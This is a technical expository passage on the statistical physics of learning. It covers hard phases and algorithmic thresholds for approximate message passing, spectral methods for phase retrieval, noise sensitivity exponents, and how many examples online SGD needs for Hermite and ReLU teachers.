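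Barbier and colleagues note that an earlier physics paper had already found the value 1.493, but without giving it an algorithmic meaning. Another paper found metastable states up to at least α ≈ 1.628 and speculated that Gibbs sampling, which draws weight vectors from the posterior by changing them a little at a time, could not reach perfect generalisation before that point. If so, AMP succeeds with fewer examples than Gibbs sampling.

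### The comparison with a supercooled liquid

Pure water can remain liquid well below its freezing point. Ice is the more stable state, but a small crystal takes energy to form and tends to melt unless it exceeds a critical size. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2011) describes this barrier in simulations of water. The times until crystallisation followed an exponential distribution, as expected if freezing depends on a rare random event whose probability stays constant over time.

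In the hard phase, the teacher corresponds to the ice and the lower peak to the supercooled liquid. A learning algorithm that wanders at random through the posterior starts in the liquid state, because nearly all weight vectors have overlap close to 0 with the teacher. To reach the teacher, it has to pass through the dip.

Water molecules interact only with their neighbours, so a crystal can start in one place, and the barrier to freezing does not depend on the volume of water. In a perceptron, every example involves all d weights, so no small group of weights can settle into the teacher's values on its own. A fixed fraction of them has to change together, so the barrier grows in proportion to d. At α = 1.35 the dip is about 0.02 lower than the peak, which suggests an escape time of order e^(0.02d), or about 500 million for d = 1,000 and 10⁸⁷ for d = 10,000. The 0.02 is a rough guide, because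 f(q) is guaranteed to equal the free entropy only at its highest point. AMP does not move at random, so in the limit of large d it never leaves the lower peak.

The picture leaves out some of the difficulty. *Glassy nature of the hard phase in inference problems* (2018) reports that the hard phase is glassy, meaning that the liquid state itself breaks up into many separate states that can trap a random search. The paper also describes it as an open problem to find a solid physical explanation for why inference algorithms cannot get through the hard phase.

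### Where AMP itself breaks

AMP requires the teacher's model, because the functions that update g_i and a_j contain the label rule, the noise level and the weight distribution. If any of these is wrong, the Nishimori identity fails and the student's uncertainty V no longer matches its actual error. State evolution must then track more than one number, and the fixed point need not be optimal. Aubin and colleagues point out that in practice nobody knows the teacher's model. Using a wrong model deliberately might even help, and *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) lists as an open question whether message passing with a wrong model could lower the algorithmic threshold.

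AMP also needs inputs whose entries are nearly independent. The correction V g_i accounts for an echo that returns through the same weight. If the input entries are strongly correlated, echoes also return through other weights, the correction removes the wrong amount, and the estimates can oscillate or diverge. Variants such as vector approximate message passing are designed for some kinds of correlated inputs. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (Aubin, 2020) includes a section on AMP beyond independent entries.

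### What other solvers achieve

Other algorithms for the binary perceptron often have the easier goal of finding any student that fits all the examples. Below α = 1.245 there are exponentially many such students. Nearly all of them are isolated, but *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) showed that there are also rare, dense clusters, which solvers find. Malatesta and colleagues estimate that these clusters persist up to α ≈ 1.154. Between that point and 1.245, the only wrong students that still fit are isolated, and above 1.245 only the teacher fits.

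Reinforced AMP is one of the solvers that find the clusters. Ordinary AMP returns averages, many of them far from ±1, and rounding them can give a student that misclassifies training examples. The reinforced version adds a growing share of the previous field h_j to the new one, which gradually drives each estimate towards +1 or −1. In the phase diagram of Malatesta and colleagues, a student that fits every example is easy to find below α ≈ 1.154, where it differs from the teacher, and above AMP's threshold, where it is the teacher. They expect the search to be hard between these two values.

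Malatesta and colleagues studied the hard phase without requiring a perfect fit, instead giving each training error a finite penalty. They found that reinforced AMP could reach students with a few training errors in a wide region of the landscape. Their calculations show that these students make fewer mistakes on new inputs than a typical student drawn from the posterior, though they still differ from the teacher. They also ran tests with random binary labels and 8,000 weights, which confirmed that the algorithm succeeds at higher α when more training errors are allowed.

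General-purpose methods do worse than AMP. Barbier and colleagues found that a tuned logistic regression, which fits continuous weights, does not reach perfect generalisation near α = 1.493. On the symmetric door, their neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately and needed considerably more examples than AMP. *Generalization learning in a perceptron with binary synapses* (2012) presents an online rule that handles one example at a time and stores only a small hidden counter for each weight. Its solving time grows roughly as d√(ln d), slightly faster than linearly.

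Simulated annealing starts with large random changes to the weights and slowly reduces them. Benedetti and colleagues cite numerical evidence that a variant coupling several copies of the student also stops at AMP's threshold. But experiments on small networks can mislead. *Improving Generalization by Permutation Routing Across Model Copies* (2026), for example, tests annealing methods on 1,000 weights with α between 1.2 and 1.9. At this size the rough escape time above is only about 500 million steps, which a long run can reach. Success at d = 1,000 would therefore not show that the method runs in polynomial time.

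The difficulty also depends on the examples being random. *Active online learning in the binary perceptron problem* (2019) proves that a student that chooses its own inputs can deduce all d binary weights from d + log₂ d examples. For 10,000 weights this is 10,013 examples, fewer than even the Bayes-optimal learner needs with random inputs.

### The step from AMP to all fast algorithms

State evolution proves that AMP fails between 1.245 and 1.493, but it is only a conjecture that every other polynomial-time algorithm fails there too. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that beats AMP in the hard phase and tend to think none exists, but they call the question a formidable open problem. Aubin and colleagues add that no gradient-based, spectral or convex method had achieved a lower error than AMP in any Bayes-optimal model studied before theirs.

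The conjecture is better supported for linear-time algorithms. *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing* (2022) notes that for the vast majority of problems, researchers consider belief propagation's threshold the best that such algorithms can reach. AMP with a fixed number of rounds is in this class, since its running time is proportional to the size of the data. Polynomial time also includes algorithms whose running time grows as the square or cube of the data size. *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling* (2025) argues that these slower algorithms may have better thresholds, although it studies optimisation problems without a teacher.

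The conjecture is false in general. *Statistical physics of inference* gives the example of planted XOR-SAT, a set of parity equations with a hidden solution. A lower peak stops message passing however many equations there are, but Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time because they are linear. The sign in the perceptron's labels removes that linearity. In July 2026, Malatesta and colleagues still described the teacher as out of reach in the hard phase for stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes little when the data change slightly.

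## One hidden direction: how symmetry and noise set the threshold

On the binary perceptron, AMP learns something from any number of examples, because its overlap rises above 0 in the first round at every α. With the squared teacher, y = z², where z is the teacher's weighted sum, AMP learns nothing until α passes a threshold. The perceptron's label contains information about the sign of z, while the squared teacher's label does not.

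### Labels that carry the sign

If the label carries any information about the sign of z, a student can achieve weak recovery with one line of arithmetic:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ T(yᵢ) xᵢ.

The vector v is an average of the inputs, each multiplied by a transformed label T(y). Montanari and Wang (2026) note in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that v has a positive overlap with the teacher at every α above 0, as long as T(y) correlates with z.

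To see why, split each input into a part along the teacher's weights, whose length is z, and a part at right angles to them, which has no connection with the label. Along the teacher's direction, the terms of the sum add up to c = E[T(y) z], where E denotes an average. At right angles, they point in random directions and mostly cancel. What remains has squared length E[T(y)²]/α, because n random vectors in d dimensions cancel less well when n is small compared with d. The cosine between v and the teacher is therefore

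c / √(c² + E[T(y)²]/α),

which is positive for every positive α.

For y = sign(z) and T(y) = y, c is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and E[T(y)²] is 1. The cosine is 0.08 at α = 0.01, 0.24 at α = 0.1 and 0.62 at α = 1. If the weights are Gaussian, no student can reach a cosine above 0.1 at α = 0.01, so 0.08 is close to the best possible.

The transformation matters when the raw label does not correlate with z. For example, y = He₃(z) = z³ − 3z has zero correlation with z, so T(y) = y fails. But y and z have opposite signs when |z| is below √3, as it is for most inputs. With T(y) = −sign(y), c is 0.44 and the cosine at α = 1 is 0.40. The best transformation for any teacher is T(y) = E[z | y], the average of z over all inputs with label y.

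Perfect recovery can have a threshold even when weak recovery has none. For the ReLU teacher with Gaussian weights, Barbier and colleagues find that the examples determine the weights only above α = 2. At α = 2, the positive labels, about half of the total, give d equations for the d unknown weights. If only a fraction ρ of the weights are non-zero, the threshold falls to 2ρ. The zero labels do not lower this information-theoretic threshold, but they let AMP succeed with fewer examples than it would need using the positive labels alone.

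### Labels that hide the sign

If the teacher function is even, z and −z always give the same label. The average of z given the label is therefore zero, so the one-line estimator fails for every transformation T. The student can only use the information in the label about the absolute value of z.

We can use state evolution, the recursion that predicts AMP's overlap, to determine when this is enough. For an even teacher and weights with mean zero, q = 0 is a fixed point, so a student that starts with zero overlap stays there. We therefore need to find how a tiny overlap q changes under the recursion.

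Such a student knows a part √q V of the sum z, where V is a standard Gaussian number. Because the teacher is even, only V² is useful, and it shifts the student's expectation of z² from 1 to 1 + q(V² − 1). This changes the probability that the student gives to a label y by the relative amount

½ q (V² − 1) · E[z² − 1 | y].

A small relative change ε in the probabilities provides ε²/2 nats of information on average. Since (V² − 1)² averages 2, the information per label is Ψ(q) − Ψ(0) ≈ κq²/4, where

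κ = E[ (E[z² − 1 | y])² ].

The first equation of state evolution, r = 2αΨ′(q), then gives r ≈ ακq. The second, q = 2ψ′(r), gives q ≈ r for any weights with mean 0 and variance 1. So each round of AMP multiplies the overlap q by ακ. If this factor is below 1, the overlap shrinks back to zero, and if it is above 1, it grows. The algorithmic threshold for weak recovery is therefore

1/α_alg = κ = E[ (E[z² − 1 | y])² ].

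The inner average is how much knowing a label y changes the expected value of z², which is 1 without the label. The outer average is over all labels.

In noiseless phase retrieval, y = z², the label determines z², so the inner average is y − 1 and κ is the variance of z², which is 2. Hence α_alg = 1/2. The teacher y = |z| has the same threshold because its labels contain the same information. No even teacher can have a lower threshold, since no label can contain more information about z² than its exact value.

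| Teacher | κ | α_alg |
|---|---|---|
| y = z² or y = \|z\| | 2 | 0.5 |
| Symmetric door: +1 if \|z\| > 0.6745, otherwise −1 | 0.735 | 1.36 |
| Cosine: y = cos(2πz) | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 4 × 10¹³ |
| Band: +1 if 0.5 < \|z\| < 1.608, otherwise −1 | 0 | infinite |

In the last row, the average of z² is 1 both inside and outside the band, so neither label changes the expected value of z². *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* (Mondelli and Montanari, 2017) constructs a smoother teacher of this kind and shows that its information-theoretic threshold is finite, so the examples contain the information, but AMP would need infinitely many examples per weight. The next section introduces the generative exponent, which measures how fast the number of examples must grow with d for such teachers.

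Symmetry can also create a wide hard phase. For the symmetric door with binary weights, the examples determine the weights when α is above 1. AMP does no better than guessing until α = 1.36, and Barbier and colleagues find that it recovers the weights perfectly only above about α = 1.566.

The effect is stronger when most weights are zero. If the teacher is y = z and only a fraction ρ of its weights are non-zero, the examples determine the weights once α exceeds ρ, and the α that AMP needs also goes to zero as ρ does. Replacing z by |z| leaves the information-theoretic threshold at ρ, but α_alg is 1/2 for every ρ because it does not depend on the distribution of the weights. With 10,000 weights of which 100 are non-zero, slightly more than 100 examples are enough to determine the weights, but AMP cannot start learning them with fewer than 5,000.

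Montanari and Wang report the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves weak recovery below α_alg. Defilippis and colleagues cite proofs that AMP is optimal among first-order iterative methods, which repeatedly multiply vectors by the table of inputs. The cosine teacher, discussed below, shows that the conjecture requires some noise in the labels.

### How AMP starts from nothing

Even above α_alg, AMP needs a small perturbation to leave q = 0. Barbier and colleagues broke the symmetry by running AMP with a slightly wrong teacher function. A simpler way is to start from a random vector, which has a cosine of about 1/√d with the teacher that AMP can amplify.

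Proving that a random start works is difficult. The standard proof of state evolution covers a fixed number of rounds as d grows, but an overlap of 1/√d needs a number of rounds proportional to log d to reach a fixed size. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Chen, Shen and Xu, 2026) proved that random starts work for every α above 1/2. Each early round multiplies the signal by √(2α) and adds a random perturbation of typical size √(5/d), which is about as large as the signal at first. The perturbations can push the overlap in either direction, but they soon leave the signal large enough that the multiplication outweighs later perturbations.

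We can estimate the number of rounds needed without the perturbation. For d = 10,000, the cosine has to grow from about 0.01 to, say, 0.5. At α = 1, each round multiplies the cosine by 1.41, so this takes 11 rounds. It takes 43 rounds at α = 0.6 and about 400 at α = 0.51.

### The spectral method

A student can also reach α_alg without AMP by computing an eigenvector. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For phase retrieval, the method has three steps.

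1. Replace each label y by T(y) = (y − 1)/(y + √(2α) − 1).
2. Form the d × d matrix D = (1/n) Σᵢ T(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, where xxᵀ is the table of products of all pairs of entries of x.
3. Compute the eigenvector of D with the largest eigenvalue. This is the estimate of w⋆, up to its sign.

For the third step, the student can add a multiple of the identity matrix to D to make all eigenvalues positive, then repeatedly multiply a random vector by the result. It can do this without computing D itself, by multiplying by the inputs, then by the transformed labels, and then by the inputs again. Each round takes about as many operations as a round of AMP.

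The method works because large labels come from inputs that point along w⋆ or away from it. The expected stretching factor is E[T(y) z²] along w⋆ and E[T(y)] in any perpendicular direction. The difference, s = E[T(y)(z² − 1)], is the signal. But when n is proportional to d, chance variation spreads the other eigenvalues over a wide band, and the teacher's direction stands out only if its eigenvalue lies above that band.

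If α is large, the band has a simple shape. After subtracting the average of T, its upper edge is 2√(E[T²]/α), and random matrix theory says that an eigenvector correlated with w⋆ separates from the band when s exceeds half that edge. This requires

α > E[T(y)²]/s².

The choice T(y) = E[z² − 1 | y] minimizes the right-hand side, which then equals 1/κ, the threshold of AMP. At small α the band is lopsided and the best T is different, but Mondelli and Montanari proved that the lowest threshold any T can reach is still 1/κ.

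Mondelli and Montanari prove that T must be negative for some labels to reach the best possible threshold. Earlier spectral methods used T(y) ≥ 0 and relied on large labels, and one of the first set T(y) = y. But when n is proportional to d, the largest label gives its own input so much weight that the top eigenvector points towards that input instead of w⋆. Proofs for these methods first needed on the order of d log³ d examples, then d log d, and then a large multiple of d. Mondelli and Montanari's function never exceeds 1, so no single large label dominates, and it is strongly negative for small labels. At α = 0.6, a label of 4 gets the value 0.73 and a label of 0.01 gets −9.4. An input with a tiny label is nearly at right angles to w⋆, and the negative value steers the top eigenvector away from directions close to that input.

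They also showed that for phase retrieval this threshold is the best possible for any student. As the noise goes to zero, even the Bayes-optimal learner does no better than guessing when α is below 1/2. Weak recovery therefore has no hard phase in this problem, and the gap appears only for perfect recovery.

The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, but the method also works on more realistic ones. Mondelli and Montanari used it to recover a photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* from simulated diffraction measurements. The method gave a good estimate with 4 measurements per pixel, while an earlier spectral method needed 12 for similar quality.

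Chen and colleagues point out that AMP's early rounds approximately compute the top eigenvector of D, so AMP with a random start carries out the spectral method and then refines its result. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) uses the single-direction result as the benchmark for teachers with several hidden directions. Gradient descent on an ordinary network needs much more data. In Montanari and Wang's phase retrieval experiments, a single neuron with a random start needs α of about 6.0.

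### From partial to perfect recovery in phase retrieval

Weak recovery starts at α = 1/2, but the examples determine the weights only above α = 1. Suppose a student has d labels of the form |z|. Given the sign of each z, it would have d linear equations in d unknowns. There are 2^d possible sign patterns, and each gives a vector that fits all the labels. One more example rules out all of them except w⋆ and −w⋆.

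AMP needs α above about 1.128. Chen and colleagues give a formula for this value. They describe AMP's estimate as the teacher's weights times a coefficient ρ, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. With μ = ρ², the cosine between estimate and teacher is √(μ/(1 + μ)). In each round, μ is multiplied by α times a factor that depends only on μ:

| AMP's cosine with the teacher | μ | Factor, before multiplying by α |
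|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 2 |
| 0.92 | 5.5 | 0.886 |
| close to 1 | very large | close to 1 |

The factor varies with the cosine and is lowest at 0.92, which explains all three thresholds. AMP can leave a cosine of 0 only if 2α > 1, or α > 1/2. Very close to a cosine of 1, the estimate keeps improving if α > 1. To get from 0 to 1, however, AMP has to pass the lowest point, which requires 0.886α > 1, or α > 1.128. For α between 1 and 1.128, AMP stops below a cosine of 0.92, although a student that started near the teacher would reach a cosine of 1. At α = 1.128, AMP's final cosine jumps from 0.92 to 1.

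*Phase retrieval in high dimensions* (Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) calculates the thresholds for complex weights and inputs, which are usual in optics and crystallography. Each label is then the magnitude of a complex sum. The paper also covers input matrices with orthogonal columns.

| Weights and inputs | AMP: weak recovery | Examples determine the weights | AMP: perfect recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
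| Real, Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.128 |
| Complex, Gaussian | 1 | 2 | 2.027 |
| Real, orthogonal columns | 1.5 | 1 | 1.584 |
| Complex, orthogonal columns | 2 | 2 | 2.265 |

Complex weights have twice as many unknowns, which doubles the first two thresholds for Gaussian inputs. The hard phase shrinks to a width of 0.027. For real inputs with orthogonal columns, those two thresholds swap order, so between α = 1 and α = 1.5 the examples determine every weight, yet AMP cannot improve on a random guess. Maillard and colleagues ran the version of AMP designed for such inputs on 8,192 examples, and its errors agreed well with these predictions. They also recovered a 77 × 102 pixel image from Fourier measurements, which are far from Gaussian. Recovery became perfect at a ratio of 2.3, just above the predicted 2.265.

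A very different algorithm avoids the hard phase. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can recover the weights from only d + 1 noiseless examples. It starts from the fact that d + 1 vectors in d dimensions always satisfy a linear relation, λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0. The same relation must hold for the teacher's sums, so

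ε₁λ₁|z₁| + … + ε_{d+1}λ_{d+1}|z_{d+1}| = 0,

where the εᵢ are the unknown signs. The student can calculate all the other numbers. Finding the signs therefore means finding small whole numbers, here +1 and −1, that make a weighted sum of known numbers vanish. A procedure called LLL, which searches a lattice (a regular grid of points) for short vectors, can do this if the numbers are precise enough. Once it has the signs, the student solves d linear equations. Andoni, Hsu and colleagues had proved a similar result for phase retrieval in 2017.

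The same algorithm learns the cosine teacher y = cos(2πz) from d + 1 examples, whereas AMP would need about 4 × 10¹³ examples per weight according to the formula for α_alg. So without noise, neither AMP's threshold for perfect recovery nor α_alg is a limit on all fast algorithms.

The proof allows label errors of at most about exp(−(d log d)³). At d = 10 this is around 10⁻⁵³⁰⁰, far below the rounding error of an ordinary computer. The algorithm works only because the digits of an exact real number contain unlimited information. Gaussian elimination similarly relies on the absence of noise to solve parity equations. The algorithm is also slow, since the bound on LLL's running time is proportional to d⁶, which is 10¹⁸ at d = 1,000, and grows further with the number of digits.

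Noise typically also rules out perfect recovery, because q = 1 stops being a fixed point of state evolution. Weak recovery is less sensitive to noise. In complex phase retrieval with a small noise variance s², Mondelli and Montanari find that the weak-recovery threshold rises only from 1 to about 1 + s².

### What strong noise does

Strong noise can raise the threshold enormously, and by how much depends on the teacher function. Defilippis and colleagues study the labels

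y = √λ σ(z) + ξ,

where σ is an even function, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and λ sets the strength of the signal. If σ has variance 1, λ is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. At λ = 0.0001, the noise is 100 times as large as the signal.

To apply the formula for α_alg, we need the average of z² − 1 given the label. The probability density of y given z is a Gaussian curve centred on √λ σ(z). For small λ, we can expand it around the curve centred on zero:

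φ(y − √λ σ(z)) = φ(y) · [1 + √λ σ(z) He₁(y) + λ σ(z)² He₂(y)/2! + λ^{3/2} σ(z)³ He₃(y)/3! + …].

Next, multiply by z² − 1 and average over z. The first term vanishes because z² − 1 has mean zero. The term of order j becomes λ^{j/2} μ_j He_j(y)/j!, where

μ_j = E[σ(z)^j (z² − 1)].

Let β be the smallest j for which μ_j is not zero. This is the noise sensitivity exponent. The terms before it vanish and the terms after it contain higher powers of λ, so

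E[z² − 1 | y] ≈ λ^{β/2} μ_β He_β(y)/β!.

To get κ, we square this and average over y. For small λ the label is almost pure noise, hence almost a standard Gaussian number, and He_β(y)² averages β!. The result is κ ≈ λ^β μ_β²/β!, or

α_alg ≈ β! / (λ^β μ_β²), with μ_β = E[σ^β(z)(z² − 1)].

The proof sketch of Defilippis and colleagues omits the square on μ_β, but their full proof includes it.

Two teachers show what the exponent does. Both have variance 1, and both are even polynomials.

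For σ = He₂/√2, the first average is μ₁ = √2, so β = 1 and α_alg ≈ 1/(2λ), which is 5,000 examples per weight at λ = 0.0001. For σ = He₄/√24, μ₁ is zero because He₄ and He₂ are uncorrelated. The second average is μ₂ = 8, so β = 2 and α_alg ≈ 2/(64λ²) = 1/(32λ²), which is about 3.1 million examples per weight at the same λ.

The spectral method explains the difference. For σ = He₂/√2, the label correlates with z², so the student can set T(y) = y, and the signal is a constant times √λ. For σ = He₄/√24, the label does not correlate with z², and the student has to use T(y) = y² − 1. The useful part of y² is λσ(z)², which has to be detected against the random variation of ξ², whose standard deviation is √2. The signal is therefore of order λ rather than √λ. The required number of examples grows as the inverse square of the signal, so it rises from order 1/λ to order 1/λ².

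### How much information the noisy labels contain

Noise raises the information-theoretic threshold for weak recovery much less. Defilippis and colleagues prove that this threshold grows as 1/λ for every β.

We can calculate the thresholds of the two example teachers from the potential f(q). For Gaussian weights and small λ it becomes, up to a constant,

f(q) = ½ [ q + ln(1 − q) + αλ · C(q) ],

where C(q) is the average of σ(z)σ(z′) for two standard Gaussian numbers with correlation q. By the identity for Hermite polynomials, C(q) = q² for He₂/√2 and q⁴ for He₄/√24.

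With q², the highest point of the potential moves away from q = 0 when αλ passes 1/2. At λ = 0.0001, this happens at α = 5,000, which is also the algorithmic threshold, so there is no gap to leading order. With q⁴, the term that favors learning is tiny near q = 0, so a peak remains there. A second peak forms at a larger overlap and becomes the highest, at q ≈ 0.8, when αλ passes about 1.98.

| Teacher, at λ = 0.0001 | β | Information-theoretic threshold | Algorithmic threshold |
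|---|---|---|---|
| He₂/√2 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| He₄/√24 | 2 | about 20,000 | about 3.1 million |

For the second teacher, the Bayes-optimal learner's cosine with the hidden direction jumps from 0 to about 0.9 at 20,000 examples per weight. AMP does no better than guessing until it has about 160 times as many examples. This ratio grows as 1/λ, so with ten times the noise variance it would be about 1,600.

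These numbers are for even teachers. If σ(z) carries the sign of z, noise slows learning but creates no threshold, because the one-line estimator still has a positive cosine with the teacher's direction at every α.

### Which functions have which exponent

An even function has β = 1 if its He₂ coefficient is non-zero, or equivalently if it is correlated with z². This is true of z², |z|, the symmetric door and most even functions one might write down.

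Most of the remaining functions have β = 2, including He₄, He₆ and all higher even Hermite polynomials. To have β above 2, a function must satisfy both E[σ(z² − 1)] = 0 and E[σ²(z² − 1)] = 0. The square of a polynomial is usually largest at large |z|, which makes E[σ²(z² − 1)] positive. Defilippis and colleagues wrote this average as a quadratic expression in the polynomial's Hermite coefficients and checked numerically when it can become zero or negative. For even polynomials without a He₂ term, this first happens at degree 20, so all those of lower degree have β = 2.

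Exponents of 3 and 4 require careful tuning. To reach 3, Defilippis and colleagues combine a function for which the average is positive with one for which it is negative, in exactly the proportion that makes the average zero. To reach 4, they mix two functions of exponent 3 in the same way. A result by Oko and colleagues implies that the exponent can be arbitrarily large.

For some functions β is infinite. The band teacher is the simplest example. It takes only the values +1 and −1, so every odd power of σ is σ and every even power is 1. All the averages μ_j are therefore zero, and AMP fails at every noise level with any number of examples proportional to d.

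The exponent describes the limit of strong noise, but a small change to the function can alter the threshold long before that limit. Suppose we add a small He₂ part to the He₄ teacher, so that σ = 0.995 He₄/√24 + 0.1 He₂/√2. The exponent drops from 2 to 1. At λ = 0.0001, the algorithmic threshold falls from 3.1 million to about 420,000, because the He₂ part provides most of the signal that AMP can use.

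## How long stochastic gradient descent takes on polynomial and ReLU teachers

AMP and the spectral method both use formulas that depend on the teacher function. Engineers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the error on one or a few examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. Online SGD uses each example once, so the number of examples it needs equals the number of steps it takes.

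### One step of online SGD

Take the simplest student, a single neuron that already has the teacher's function g and only has to find the weights. We rescale both weight vectors to length 1, so that the weighted sums are z = w⋆ · x for the teacher and z′ = w · x for the student, and the overlap is m = w · w⋆. Online SGD repeats three operations:

1. Draw a new example (x, y).
2. Replace w by w + ηv, where η is the step size and v = (y − g(z′)) g′(z′) x is the direction in which the squared error on this example falls fastest.
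3. Rescale w to length 1.

The vector v is a multiple of the input x. The input has length about √d, but its component along the teacher's weights, z, is only of order 1, so nearly all of each step is perpendicular to those weights.

On average, though, the step also moves slightly towards the teacher. Half the average squared error is the sum of c_j²(1 − m^j) over all degrees j, by the identity for Hermite polynomials, where c_j is the teacher function's coefficient for the degree-j Hermite polynomial scaled to variance 1. Let k be the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient. Near m = 0, the error falls in proportion to m^k, so its slope is proportional to m^(k−1) and the average step raises the overlap by about η m^(k−1), ignoring constants.

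The sideways part of the step has length about η√d. It stretches w to length √(1 + η²d), and the rescaling then shrinks the overlap by a fraction η²d/2. Together,

change in m ≈ η m^(k−1) − ½ η² d m.

If η is too large, the overlap loses more from the rescaling than it gains from the pull. The best choice is η = m^(k−2)/d, which gives

change in m ≈ m^(2k−3)/(2d).

This argument comes from Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d. Adding up the changes from there until m is of order 1 gives the number of examples:

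| k | Change in m per example | Examples needed | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(2dm) | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | m/(2d) | d ln d | 6,900 |
| 3 | m³/(2d) | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | m⁵/(2d) | d³/2 | 500 million |

For k of 3 or more, the total is d^(k−1)/(k−2). These totals are only orders of magnitude, because the constants depend on the teacher. For every k, a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information to find w⋆ to any fixed accuracy. At k = 3 and d = 1,000, online SGD needs about a million examples, while a few thousand would be enough for a student with unlimited time.

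The best step size depends on m, which is unknown during training, but a fixed step of about d^(−k/2) gives the same scaling when k is at least 2. Each step also adds random noise of order η to the overlap, which accumulates to about η√T after T steps. For k = 3, with η = d^(−3/2) and T = d², the accumulated noise is about 1/√d, as large as the starting overlap. The step has to be slightly smaller to keep the noise from overwhelming it, which increases the number of steps by logarithmic factors.

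### ReLU, He₂ and He₃

For the ReLU teacher, y = max(0, z), the coefficient of He₁ is ½, so k = 1. The pull towards the teacher is about η/4 even when the overlap is zero. With η = 1/d, the student reaches an overlap of 0.5 after about 2d examples. A student that starts with a slightly negative overlap also reaches 0.5, because the pull is positive on both sides of zero.

For y = He₂(z) = z² − 1, the pull is proportional to the overlap m, so m grows by a fixed percentage per example. Each doubling takes a number of examples proportional to d. At d = 1,000 the student needs four doublings to get from 0.03 to 0.5. At d = 1,000,000 it starts at 0.001 and needs nine. This increase in doublings gives the factor log d. A student with a negative overlap is pulled towards −w⋆, which produces the same labels.

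With y = He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, the pull is proportional to the square of the overlap, m². At a starting overlap of 0.03, it has only a thousandth of its full strength. The first doubling of the overlap uses three quarters of the million examples, and the second uses three sixteenths. At an overlap of 0.25, a doubling takes only about 12,000 examples. Half of all random starts fail because their overlap is negative, and the pull raises it only towards zero, where the pull vanishes.

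The information exponent k can change abruptly with the teacher function. The teacher y = z has k = 1, and so does y = z³, because z³ = He₃(z) + 3z includes a linear term. But y = z³ − 3z equals He₃(z), so it has k = 3.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, named k the information exponent and proved these rates. For k of 3 or more, online SGD that starts with positive overlap recovers the teacher perfectly if it has somewhat more than d^(k−1) log² d examples. With far fewer than d^(k−1) examples, the overlap stays close to zero for the whole run, provided the step size is small enough that random sideways motion doesn't take over.

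They also proved that when k is 2 or more, the student uses nearly all the data to reach its first visible overlap. Once it has a fixed positive overlap, a number of examples proportional to d brings the overlap close to 1, for any k. In simulations with d = 3,000, they gave the student 100 examples per weight for y = z² and 30,000 per weight, or 90 million in total, for y = z³ − 3z. When they started the student at an overlap of 0.5, 500 examples per weight were more than enough for both teachers, and all runs followed nearly the same curve.

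The student may also have a different function from the teacher. The pull at each degree is then proportional to the product of the teacher's and the student's coefficients, so the teacher He₂ exerts no pull on a linear student. If the coefficients at degree 2 have opposite signs, the pull leads back to zero overlap. Ben Arous and colleagues also describe a case in which the products at degrees 2 and 4 are equal in size but opposite in sign. The student then learns as quickly as for k = 2 until its overlap reaches about 0.71, where it stays.

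### Smoothing the loss

Damian, Nichani and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed from d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2) by changing the loss that SGD minimises. Their smoothed loss at w is the average error over weights some distance from w. Each of these weights is w + λu rescaled to length 1, and the average is over all unit vectors u at right angles to w. The distance λ can be as large as d^(1/4), several times the length of w.

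For He₃ we can see why this helps. The error depends on the cube of the overlap. At the displaced point the overlap is (m + λs)/λ for large λ, where s = u · w⋆ is a random number of typical size 1/√d. The odd powers of s average to zero, so

average of (m + λs)³ ≈ m³ + 3mλ²/d.

The second term is linear in m, so the pull no longer vanishes at m = 0. After the division by λ³, the pull at the start is about 3/(λd), compared with 3/d without smoothing. Smoothing weakens the pull by a factor of λ, but it shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of λ³, because averaging over many directions cancels most of the noise from a single example.

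Smoothing stops helping when the overlap reaches λ/√d, where the m³ term begins to dominate. Reaching that overlap takes about d²/λ² examples, and the student then needs about d/m² = d²/λ² more. With λ = d^(1/4), the total is about d^(3/2), or 32,000 examples at d = 1,000, compared with a million without smoothing.

The theorem holds for every k ≥ 3. In experiments with Hermite teachers of degree 3, 4 and 5 and d between 256 and 8,192, the number of examples grew roughly as d^(k/2).

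Ordinary SGD might do something similar without explicit averaging. With small batches, the weights jitter around their path, and over longer times they follow a loss averaged over the jitter. Damian, Nichani and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a well-chosen step size and batch size also needs only about d^(k/2) examples.

The gradient of the squared error depends on the labels only through averages of y times some function of x. According to lower bounds discussed in a later section, any fast algorithm with this restriction needs about d^(k/2) examples. To learn from fewer, the student has to use the labels in some other way.

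### Reading the labels of He₃

As z increases, He₃(z) rises to 2 at z = −1, falls to −2 at z = 1, and passes 2 again at z = 2. A label above 2 can therefore only come from z > 2, and a label below −2 only from z < −2. The student can set T(y) to the sign of y when |y| > 2 and to 0 otherwise, then average T(y)x over the examples, as in the one-line estimator of the previous section.

With d = 1,000 and 1,000 examples, only about 46 labels are larger than 2 in absolute value. The average built from these 46 examples has a cosine of about 0.45 with the teacher's weights, slightly better than the 0.40 from T(y) = −sign(y), which uses all the labels. Online SGD on the raw labels would need about a million examples to reach a similar cosine.

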